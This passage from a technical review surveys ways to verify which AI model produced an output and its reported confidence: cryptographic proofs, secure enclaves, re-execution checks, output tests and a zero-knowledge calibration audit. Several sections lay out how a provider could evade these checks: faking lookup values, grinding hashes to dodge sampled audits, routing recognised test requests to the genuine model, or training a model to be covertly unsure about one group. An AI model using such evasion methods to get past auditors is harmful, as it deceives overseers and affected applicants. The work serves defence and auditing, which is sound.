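Softmax, the step that turns raw scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, which addition and multiplication alone cannot reproduce exactly. Provers therefore publish a table of permitted inputs and outputs. When Sable chooses a token at a temperature of 1, it measures scores in units of 1/256 and looks up 4,096 × e^(−gap/256), rounded to a whole number. The gap between the lender's raw scores of 2 and 0 is 512 units, for which the table gives 554. The confidence is then 4,096/(4,096 + 554), or 88.09%, compared with an exact value of 88.08%.

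If the lender wanted to turn this applicant away, it could replace 554 with 3,000, and the confidence would drop to 58%. A lookup argument prevents this by showing that every pair the provider used is in the table. Solberg uses one called LogUp. The provider first folds each pair of input and output into a single number aᵢ, and states how often, m(v), it used each table entry v. The auditor then checks at a random point Z whether

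Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v).

A false pair adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides agree for very few values of Z. The exception is when the provider uses the same false pair p times, because the fractions then add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero in this arithmetic. A run of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times p, so Sable splits them into chunks of about a billion and checks each chunk separately.

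Solberg adds up all the ways a false statement could pass verification and gets a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹. A provider that tries many proofs offline multiplies that chance by the number of attempts, but it remains negligible.

### Integer models and the confidence users see

Most AI services compute in floating point, which rounds after every step, so the result can change slightly with the order of additions or the number of requests the server handles at once. A proof needs a function that always gives the same result, so most provers replace the model with an integer version.

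In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) distinguish the original statement, M(x) = y, from the one a prover handles, M_Q(x) = y_Q, where M_Q is the integer version of the model M. They measure the distance between the two models as the average of d(M(x), M_Q(x)) over typical inputs, where d can be any measure of disagreement, such as a difference in raw scores or in which token ranks first. For a user who relies on the model's confidence, the natural choice of d is the difference between the two models' confidences, because the integer version can give all the same answers as the original but with different probabilities.

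A tiny shift can change the outcome near a threshold. If the gap between the lender's two raw scores is 0.42 in floating point and 0.40 in the integer version, the confidence is 60.3% in floating point and 59.9% in the integer version. With a threshold of 60%, the floating-point version decides the application and the integer version abstains. Both are genuine outputs, but a lender that may report whichever it prefers can choose the outcome for every applicant this close to the threshold.

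In tests on nine language models, Yoon and colleagues found that rounding the activations, the values passed between layers, reduced quality much more than rounding the weights. Lookup tables sometimes reduced it the most. In several large models, the main source of the loss was the table for the inverse square root in a normalisation step, and enlarging only that table restored nearly the original quality. Their simulation left some operations in floating point, including the calculation of attention scores, so a complete integer model could lose more quality. Such rounding is hard to avoid because proving floating-point arithmetic directly could, by their estimate, take more than 1,200 times as long.

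Lim and Yong's first integer version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, kept only 12 bits for the main stream of values between layers, and it produced nonsense. A proof that this model had run correctly would still have been valid. With about 24 bits, the integer model's top token matched the floating-point model's at 84.8 to 84.9% of 334,705 positions in WikiText-2, a standard text collection.

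Sable's integer version agrees with its floating-point original at 86.3% of positions on the same collection. Its perplexity is 8.3% higher, which means it gives the actual next token nearly 8% less probability, taking the geometric mean. On two other models, Solberg found that accuracy on exam-style benchmarks hardly changed, staying within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures don't include a calibration error. An auditor who wants one has to run the calibration audit on the integer model, and the provider then has to serve that model to users.

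An integer version can also leave the provider some choice over the results. In Lim and Yong's prover, the check on normalisation steps accepts a range of results, and they have not shown that every result in the range leads to the same reply. Solberg rules this out for Sable by proving that each step has exactly one acceptable result, which is what "bit-exact" means here. This matters more for confidence than for answers, because a small change can move a probability across a threshold without changing the prediction.

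Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of FlashProve, a prototype from the AI company Anthropic, on 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. None of them matched the integer model's top choice at every position. According to Solberg, the integer and floating-point versions of the model disagree at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If disagreements were independent and occurred at 7% of positions, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would have none. A mismatch is therefore no evidence that the provider swapped the model.

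### What full proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on an Nvidia A100, which is the source of the often-quoted "15 minutes". In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. Several systems published since then are much faster.

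| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | Not listed |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one CPU core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 | About 110 | 18.8 MB | 21 s on one CPU thread |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 0.2 to 0.6 s |

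The rows differ in hardware, input length and security level, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Sable's figure is for 4,096 tokens, which took 92.5 seconds. Solberg says that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. The published timings give the same range, so the comparison is between a 2024 result on an A100 and a result on a newer GPU, and the newer hardware probably accounts for part of the gain. FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

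NanoZK is missing from the table because Wang has not yet measured a complete language model. On a CPU, proving one transformer block with a width of 128 values took 94.2 seconds. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 blocks with a width of 768. Wang projects that a GPU would take about 68 seconds per GPT-2 block, or 14 minutes for the whole model. NanoZK's lookup tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001, much less than Sable's loss, but this figure covers only the effect of the tables, and only on small models.

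Xia and colleagues explain why proving takes so much longer than running the model. GPUs are fastest at low-precision multiplication, but proofs need exact arithmetic in a field. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, which together take up far more memory than the model itself. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to run its integer model on it, at a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

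Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals some of the encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could reconstruct all of them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's throughput, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

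Infobae also lists the prototype's limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than most real conversations contain, and hides the weights but not the architecture. It assumes deterministic decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. The time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. According to Solberg, a proof covers one token by default and shows that it was the integer model's top choice. It doesn't show whether the model gave that token a probability of 51% or 99%.

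Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, claims to have made such proofs practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the limits given in the company's technical post: a 16,000-token window, integer matrix products and "alpha results". According to the post, non-linear steps such as softmax stay in floating point, which would be an advantage for confidence values if true. But nobody outside the company can check its claim. noze notes that the company names no proof system, gives no soundness analysis and does not state the prover's memory needs, and Infobae reports that it has published no code.

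A full proof is especially useful when confidence is measured by agreement among repeated samples, because the user otherwise has to trust that the provider drew them at random. In Sable, each random choice depends on a number that the client supplies with the request, so the provider can't pick the samples it prefers. A client could ask the same question ten times, with a new number each time, and receive a proof for each reply. At Sable's rate for 4,096 tokens, the ten proofs add 64 cents. The provider could still refuse to answer when it dislikes the result, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

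### Proofs that check random parts

A provider can save money by proving only a sample. If a fraction s of the pieces is bad and the auditor picks k pieces at random, the probability of finding at least one bad piece is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

The auditor can also request proofs for a random sample of whole requests. If the lender falsifies the confidence for one applicant in 100, proofs of 299 random decisions have a 95% chance of exposing it. This works only if the lender commits to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor picked. Applicants whose decisions the auditor didn't pick still have no proof.

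Lim and Yong's method proves a sample of the steps in a single computation. The provider cuts the run into chunks, commits to the values at every boundary, and only then learns which chunks it must prove. It must always prove the first and last chunks, because they connect the run to the prompt and the reply. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong cut the run into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three random ones. The proof took 1,259 seconds on a CPU server with 2 TB of memory, and the auditor could verify it in 46.3 seconds without the weights.

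If the provider ran another model, nearly every chunk would be false, and checking one at random would probably expose the switch. A change that targets confidence can be much smaller. The lender could replace the values at one boundary in the middle with values that lead to a confidence of 55%, then compute all later chunks correctly. Only one chunk would then be false, and three random picks from the 161 in the middle would include it with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. Lim and Yong calculate that finding it with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits of the same falsification. To reach 95% in a single audit, the provider would have to prove 153 of the 161 chunks, which is almost as much work as proving them all.

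More accurate proofs of each chunk would not help, because the false chunk is usually not selected. Sable's error-correcting code avoids this problem for the weights by spreading every change widely, but Lim and Yong's protocol has no such code for the values between chunks.

The provider must also be unable to influence the sample. If a hash of its own commitments decides which chunks it proves, it can alter a boundary slightly, check the new selection, and repeat until the selection misses the false chunk. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even if each sample had a 99.9% chance of catching the false chunk, the provider would need only about 12.5 seconds on average to find one that missed it. Lim and Yong therefore require a random number from an outside source, revealed only after the provider has committed.

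*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks even less of the computation. The provider commits to the output of every neuron. The auditor picks a random neuron in the last layer and recalculates its output from the neurons that feed it, then moves to one of those and repeats this until reaching the input. Checking isolated neurons instead of a path worked badly, because differences between two models often showed up only in late layers. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The proof reveals some weights and intermediate values, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

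The protocol assumes trace separation, which means that if two models behave very differently, their internal values also differ in so many places that a random path will probably hit an inconsistency. Anchuri and colleagues found that this held for an image classifier, ResNet-18, and for Llama-2-7B, and several attempts to forge the internal values failed. But their formal guarantee covers only a provider that uses a model with substantially different behaviour. A model that gives the same answers but is less confident about one small group differs very little from the original on most inputs, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

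### FlashProve-Next and the missing probabilities

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tries to avoid the integer version. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point software and records the values at the boundaries between steps. After the reply, the provider proves randomly chosen steps, and each step passes if its result is within the rounding error the hardware could have caused. Because every check starts from the recorded values, rounding errors don't build up from step to step. The commitment also covers hidden prompts, so a provider cannot quietly add an instruction to sound unsure.

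In tests on five models, about 3.8 million checks of individual steps produced no false rejections. The proofs are at an earlier stage. A proof with 153 samples for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Song's security guarantee applies only when at least a fraction σ of the computation, weighted by cost, is wrong, or at least a fraction ρ of the tokens violates the committed sampling rule. Both thresholds are 0.5 by default. Song writes that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still be accepted. This may understate what the checks catch. The default settings draw 105 samples from each of three pools, so if one failed check is enough for rejection, a provider with a fault that large would almost certainly be rejected.

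Sampling is less reliable at catching small faults. If 1% of the computation is wrong, 105 samples miss it 35% of the time, so a provider that can discard failed attempts would need about three tries to pass. The provider can tighten the thresholds to 0.1, but this raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

The first version also doesn't cover log-probabilities, the form in which interfaces usually report token probabilities. The proof recalculates the raw scores at sampled steps to check the choice of token, but the statement it proves doesn't include the probability the provider reports. A provider could therefore run the advertised model, return its genuine reply with a valid proof, and report 55% for an answer to which the model gave 90%.

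Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. The stated number takes up only a few tokens, so changing "90%" to "55%" in a long reply falls far below the threshold ρ. Song acknowledges that the system does not protect against small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full computation. Repeated sampling is also vulnerable, because the provider contributes a random number of its own, and Song does not rule out that the provider could try several until it gets a result it likes.

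A later version could add log-probabilities to the statement. But a proof that accepts any result within rounding error could presumably show only that a probability lies within a range. If that range were 59% to 61%, the applicant still would not know whether the lender's system should have abstained.

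## Weaker evidence of which model ran: secure hardware, re-execution and output tests

A full cryptographic proof takes dozens of times as much computing as generating the answer it covers. Sampled proofs take less, but they can miss a small change to the reported confidence. Other methods lack a mathematical guarantee and rely on a chip that signs a record of the software it runs, a second run by someone who has the model's weights, or statistics about the service's answers.

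### From measured boot to a signed confidence

Many modern processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area whose memory the processor encrypts. Even the machine's operating system can't read the program's data or alter its execution. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about which software it has loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how an AI service can use enclaves to keep users' data and the model's weights secret. The same hardware can provide evidence of which model produced a number. For the lender, the chain would look like this:

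1. As the system starts, the hardware hashes the boot code, the operating system and the enclave program. Engineers call this measured boot. Special registers store the hashes, and in the usual design each new hash is combined with the previous ones, so software that loads later can't erase the record.
2. The lender sends its encrypted weights into the enclave, where the program decrypts and hashes them.
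3. The program runs the model on the applicant's data and computes the prediction and the confidence.
4. The processor signs the registers, the hash of the weights, the applicant's data and the output, using a key designed never to leave the chip.

The auditor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the expected program and the audited model.

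Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the enclave program as a generic loader that can run many different models, so the registers alone identify only the loader, not the model it ran. To identify the model as well, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) has the program include a hash of the model's weights in the signed statement, together with the prompt and the reply.

The auditor also has to know what the program does, because a loader could hash the advertised weights and then run different ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting all parties inspect the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and hash.

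If the program computes the confidence inside the enclave and the signed output includes it, the attestation covers the exact number, such as the 59.9% that the lender's model computed. The enclave runs ordinary floating-point software, so the provider doesn't need an integer version of its model. The attestation doesn't cover a number that the lender rescales or adds after the output leaves the enclave.

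### Running the audit inside the hardware

Schnabl and colleagues also use the enclave for the audit. The provider loads its encrypted weights, the auditor loads encrypted test cases and the code that scores them, and neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall result with an attestation. Another enclave later serves users, and it shuts down if the hash of its weights doesn't match the one recorded in the audit. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the prompt and the audit result.

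The provider never sees the auditor's cases, so it cannot recognise them and alter its answers. Schnabl and colleagues tested accuracy, summaries and toxicity, not calibration, but an auditor could load code that computes the expected calibration error (ECE).

Their protocol also lets a provider have a compressed version of its model audited and then serve the full model, with an attestation that the compressed version was derived from the full one. Compression can shift the probabilities, so a calibration audit should test the version that serves users, as with integer models.

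The signature protects only what the signed statement contains. In the published pseudocode for the audit, that statement contains the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, although the accompanying text says it binds all three. If the pseudocode were implemented as written, someone who controls the machine could replace the result without invalidating the signature.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an Amazon enclave without GPU access. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with ordinary servers.

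| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because Amazon's system needs a larger machine to host it. The rest of the overhead comes from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for the CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, their table gives about 48 times, similar to the overhead of the fastest cryptographic proofs. They expect a production system with suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own secure mode.

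### Whom the hardware asks users to trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's signing keys and chips. Song adds that it depends on the firmware and on resistance to side channels, which are indirect leaks such as timing. Song also says that it doesn't extend to AI chips such as Google's TPUs. In the prototype, Amazon designed the security system and ran the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. But the weights or the test cases could leak from each additional system.

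Enclaves protect far better against hostile software than against a person with access to the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks, such as reading data that lingers in memory chips after the power goes off, among the risks inherent in the hardware. They note that some of these risks may fall outside the threat model, the set of attacks that a system is meant to withstand. They also quote the industry's definition of its aim, which is to make attacks economically or logically unviable rather than impossible. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware, including in 2025, although RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

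These exclusions matter a great deal when the provider owns the machine. A lender that keeps the server on its own premises could physically attack the hardware, which may not withstand it. If the lender obtained a signing key, it could sign any confidence it liked. Renting the machine from a cloud company that has no stake in the lender's decisions reduces this risk.

### Repeating the computation

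Someone who holds the weights can check an answer by running the model again. They feed the prompt and the finished reply into the model together, and a single pass gives the activations and raw scores at every position. This is much faster than generating the reply again token by token.

Two honest runs of the same model often differ slightly because of floating-point rounding. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment that gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times. The model always chose its most probable token, yet the runs produced 80 different replies. A checker therefore has to decide how much difference rounding can explain.

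In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) compare only the largest activations, which rounding disturbs least. When they recomputed the last layer's activations for 2,000 prompts, the exponent, which sets a number's rough size, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but for only 91.5% of all 4,096. For every 32 tokens, the provider encodes the 128 largest values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the values and accepts the reply if at most 38 exponents differ and the finer digits are close enough. In their experiments, the check detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

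*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using the method to train a reasoning model with the help of untrusted outside computers. Checks took as little as a hundredth of the time of the original runs. The checkers could test only a random sample of batches, because the operators did not know which ones would be checked and lost rewards if they failed a check.

Karvonen and colleagues dispute that TOPLOC can detect small changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. They blame its single fixed threshold for all models. When they fitted the decision rule to each model, they could detect 4-bit quantization from TOPLOC's values within a few tokens. Their version, Activation-DiFR, uses a random projection to shrink thousands of activations to a few numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them. It needs 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

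Their other method, Token-DiFR, needs no data beyond the reply. Many services choose each token by adding random noise to the raw scores and taking the highest total. If provider and checker generate the noise from the same starting number, or seed, they should nearly always choose the same token, and in the tests they did so more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker calculates a margin:

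margin = (score + noise of the checker's token) − (score + noise of the provider's token)

Suppose the checker's totals are 3.52 for "approve" and 3.50 for "refuse". If the provider wrote "refuse", the margin is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it wrote a word with a total of 0.50, the margin is 3.02. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.9% of margins were at most 0.12.

A single token is rarely conclusive, so the checker averages the margins over many. Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that text from an altered system looks more suspicious than text from an unaltered one. For 4-bit quantization, AUROC exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens for Token-DiFR and two tokens for Activation-DiFR. A checker who must keep false alarms rare needs more text. The table gives Token-DiFR's results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with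 false alarms kept below 1%. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the system | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored context values in 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

This test missed the change closest to tampering with confidence. A temperature of 1.1 would lower the lender's 88% to 86%, and a shift that small seldom changes which token is chosen. The test did detect the change within a few thousand tokens when provider and checker used the same hardware and software, so the failure isn't inherent in the method.

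Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, at which the model always picks its most likely token, so they needed no seed. Two services were close to their advertised configurations, and three diverged more from the reference. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service runs something different from the reference, but not that it is cheating or that its answers are worse. A dishonest provider could also evade the test by behaving honestly only at temperature zero.

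### A changed confidence next to an unchanged reply

Whether re-execution exposes a false confidence figure depends on where the figure appears. Suppose the lender's language model writes "I'm 90% sure" and the lender changes this to "I'm 55% sure". The lender can then run the advertised model over the edited text and report the resulting activations, which will match the checker's exactly. Karvonen and colleagues point out that activations show only that a text and a computation are consistent, not that the model wrote the text.

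Token-DiFR would often detect an edited confidence figure, because the model would have written a different number with the agreed seed. But averaging over a long reply dilutes the effect of one odd token, and even in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the checker's sampling rule would have excluded about one token in 2,500. One mismatch is therefore weak evidence, but repeated mismatches at the confidence figure across many replies would be hard to explain innocently. A checker who cares about confidence should examine those tokens separately.

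If the lender changes only the probability reported alongside the reply, neither TOPLOC nor DiFR will detect it, because the tokens and activations are genuine and the methods don't check the reported number. The checker could easily catch the change, though, by calculating the true probability from the raw scores that the second run also produces. Karvonen and colleagues mention a method called LOGIC that makes this kind of comparison. The provider reports the 20 highest log-probabilities at selected positions, and the checker recomputes them. The checker could expose a report of 55% where the model computed 90%, but because of rounding it might not be able to settle a case right at the lender's threshold.

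A client of a closed model can't re-execute it because, as Song notes, the client lacks the weights, the seed and the full text that the model received, including hidden instructions. Re-execution works for open models served by third parties and for companies that want to check their own servers. A regulator could also order the lender to hand over its weights in confidence, and the regulator could then repeat a random sample of real decisions. Applicants would have to trust the regulator instead of the lender. If the lender handed over the wrong weights, the repeated decisions would not match the ones that applicants had received.

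### Comparing answers with a trusted reference

Someone with neither the weights nor an attestation can still run an output test. They send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then check whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) measures how similar answers are within the reference set, within the service's set, and between the two. Suppose the reference answers "yes" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.68, two service answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.56. The test statistic is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, and it would be zero if the distributions were the same. For full replies, the test compares the texts position by position. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026)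 puts the requirement at 200 to 250 requests per test and ten tests per verdict, or 2,000 to 2,500 requests in total, plus as many answers from the reference.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only about 100 requests to the service, but also 100 reference answers for each request. The test ranks the service's answer among the reference answers by the probability that the reference model gives to each. If the service is running the reference model, every rank is equally likely. The test was good at detecting hidden instructions in the prompt, which a provider could use to make a model sound unsure. But it could not reliably detect versions of Gemma and Mistral compressed to 8 bits, and neither could two alternative tests, one of them based on the same statistic as Model Equality Testing.

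Wu and colleagues, at Tencent, sent 600 one-token requests to each of six third-party services that offered a DeepSeek model, and to DeepSeek's own service as a control. The requests repeated 12 fixed prompts, 50 times each. For each prompt, they compared the share q of each answer with its probability p under the reference, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q × ln(q/p)

A shift from 80% "yes" to 60% gives a divergence of 0.105. After a correction for chance, the control's divergence averaged −0.0007, while those of the six third-party services ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. The test rejected all six services but not the control. The test can't show whether a service used a different model, lower precision or other settings. The divergences had little relation to accuracy on a set of hard science questions, so an auditor who measured only accuracy could have missed them.

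Such tests can reveal changes in the percentages that a model states in its text, and in the confidence that a user estimates from how often each answer recurs. They don't examine token probabilities that the provider reports separately, but a user can check those with the same repeated requests. Suppose a service reports a probability of 55% for an answer and then gives that answer in 18 of 20 attempts. If 55% were correct, a result at least that high would occur only about once in a thousand sets of 20 attempts. This assumes that the service samples from the same probabilities it reports. Three of the services that Wu and colleagues examined, including the control, reported probabilities, and divergences calculated from those agreed closely with divergences calculated from the text. Wu and colleagues treat this agreement as descriptive because three services are too few for a firm conclusion.

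### When the provider swaps models only occasionally

Output tests get much weaker when the provider diverts only some requests. If a complete swap moves the share of "yes" from 80% to 60%, swapping one request in ten moves it only to 78%, and the divergence drops from 0.105 to about 0.001. In the Tencent test, the 95% interval for the control ran from −0.014 to 0.019, so a difference this small would be indistinguishable from noise. The number of requests needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the diverted share, so detecting a swap of one in ten takes about 100 times as many as detecting a complete one. Output tests would therefore be unlikely to catch a lender that tampered with the confidence of one applicant in 100.

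Wu and colleagues added a second test for services that deviate only occasionally. Each service writes 20 texts of 500 tokens, and the test measures how surprising each text is under the reference, relative to the level expected for the reference's own writing. One service had the lowest typical deviation of all seven but the second-highest maximum, which an average would hide. Twenty texts are too few to estimate how often a rare swap occurs.

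The provider may also recognise the test. Someone who sends the same 12 prompts 50 times each is easy to spot, and the provider could route those requests to the genuine model. Adding fresh random text to each prompt stops the provider from preparing answers in advance, but not from recognising the pattern. Cai and colleagues examined this kind of evasion as well as random substitution, quantization and limited disclosure by providers. They tried several detection methods, from asking a model to identify itself to comparing log-probabilities. According to Wu and colleagues, that work makes a case for secure hardware.

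Output tests also need a reference that the tester has reason to trust. A tester can get one when checking resellers of an open model, or of a model that its developer also sells directly, but not when checking the lender, whose model exists nowhere else.

The table compares these methods with a full cryptographic proof.

| Method | What one must trust | Cost | Who needs the weights | Is the confidence value covered? |
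|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the verifier's software | About 40 to 95 times the computing time of the model itself | Only the provider | Yes, if the proven statement includes it, but usually for an integer version of the model |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer, the enclave program and the chip's physical security | About 48 times GPU inference in a CPU prototype, perhaps 5 times with suitable GPUs | Only the provider | Yes, if the enclave computes it and the signed output includes it |
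| Re-execution | The party that repeats the run | One fast pass for each answer checked | The provider and the checker | Only if the checker also compares the reported number, and only within rounding error |
| Output tests | The reference, and that the provider treats test requests like any others | About 100 to 2,500 requests per verdict, plus reference answers | The provider and whoever runs the reference | Only on average, and only if it shows in the text or in repeated answers |

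## A combined protocol tested: calibration proved in zero knowledge

A lender that trained its model to be unsure about certain applicants would pass all four methods in the table, because the low confidence scores come from the advertised model. Confidential Guardian, which Rabanser and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, addresses this case by combining a calibration audit with verifiable inference. The provider commits to its model and proves, without revealing it, that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on a reference set.

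### The attack it has to catch

Rabanser and colleagues first prove that a provider can always build such a model. Take any feed-forward network and any box-shaped region of inputs, such as applicants aged 18 to 35 with a credit score between 300 and 600. Their lemma says that there is a second network that adds constants of the provider's choice, zero or more, to the raw scores inside the box and changes nothing outside it. (The outputs of the neurons in their construction can't jump, so the shift has to build up over a margin at the edge of the box. The provider can make this margin as thin as it likes.)

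Suppose an applicant's raw scores are 2 for "repays" and 0 for "defaults", which gives a confidence of 88%. If the second network adds 1.76 to the score for "defaults", the confidence drops to 56% and the prediction stays the same. But the network adds the same constant for everyone in the box, so an applicant whose score for "repays" was only 1 higher than for "defaults" would now get the prediction "defaults". Finer control takes more neurons, and Rabanser and colleagues call the construction cumbersome in practice.

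Mirage, their training method, aims for one fixed confidence throughout the region. For a model that chooses among C answers, the target for the right answer is

ε + (1 − ε)/C,

and the target for each wrong answer is (1 − ε)/C. The provider chooses ε between 0 and 1, and it is exactly the lead that the right answer keeps over the others. With two answers and ε = 0.1, the right answer gets 55% and the wrong one 45%. With 20 answers and ε = 0.15, the right answer gets only 19.25%, but it still comes first because every other answer gets 4.25%.

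Both networks pass a proof of correct inference. Proofs of training are feasible only for simple models, so Rabanser and colleagues test the effect on calibration instead.

### What the provider proves

The protocol needs a reference set, a number of bins B and a tolerance α, which both parties know. It then runs as follows:

1. The lender commits to its model, and to the data and true label of each reference case.
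2. For each case, the lender proves which probabilities the committed model computes. The largest one determines the prediction and the confidence. The auditor sees none of these values.
3. The lender proves which bin each case belongs to and updates three totals for that bin: the number of cases, the sum of their confidences, and the number of right answers. A special kind of array lets it prove each update without showing which bin it changed.
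4. For each bin, the lender proves whether the number of right answers and the sum of confidences differ by at most α times the number of cases. It then reveals a single result, which is a pass only if every bin meets this condition.

Multiplying α by the number of cases gives the same answer as dividing the difference by it, and it avoids a division inside the proof. With α = 0.10, the lender's 1,000 past loans from the first example would give these figures:

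| Confidence bin | Cases | Right answers | Sum of confidences | Difference | Allowed difference | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 10 | No |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 216 | 216 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 552 | 570 | 18 | 60 | Yes |

The lender fails, although its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.053. In the printed algorithm, Rabanser and colleagues call α a "tolerated ECE threshold", but their test is stricter because it requires every bin's gap to be at most α. ECE is the weighted average of those gaps, so a model that passes has an ECE of at most α, but a model with an ECE that low can still fail. In effect, the algorithm limits the maximum calibration error, which is the better measure for an auditor who worries about small groups.

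The stricter test also fails well-calibrated models more often, because it applies the same α to every bin, however few cases it contains. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 80% for all 100 cases in a bin. With α = 0.03, it passes only if it gets between 77 and 83 of them right, so it fails 38% of the time. The bin would need about 680 cases to bring this false-alarm rate down to 5%. Rabanser and colleagues advise auditors to consider confidence intervals when they choose α, but the algorithm does not adjust for bin size. An empty bin always passes, since both sides of the comparison are zero.

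The order of the steps also matters, because a lender that knows the reference cases before it commits could train a model to be calibrated on exactly those cases. The algorithm puts the commitment first but lists the reference set as public from the start, so the auditor has to withhold the cases until the lender has committed. Rabanser and colleagues also describe a version in which the provider supplies the cases and keeps them secret. This takes fewer resources because the provider already has suitable data, but the auditor must trust the provider to choose representative cases. The researchers suggest this version for less adversarial settings, such as quality assurance in medicine.

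The auditor learns only whether the model passed, as Rabanser stresses in the thesis. This protects the lender's model, but it makes a failure hard to investigate. The auditor doesn't learn which bin failed, by how much, or whether the model was overconfident or underconfident there. To find out whether one district is affected, the auditor would have to run the protocol again on cases from that district.

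### Why the proof convinces only the auditor

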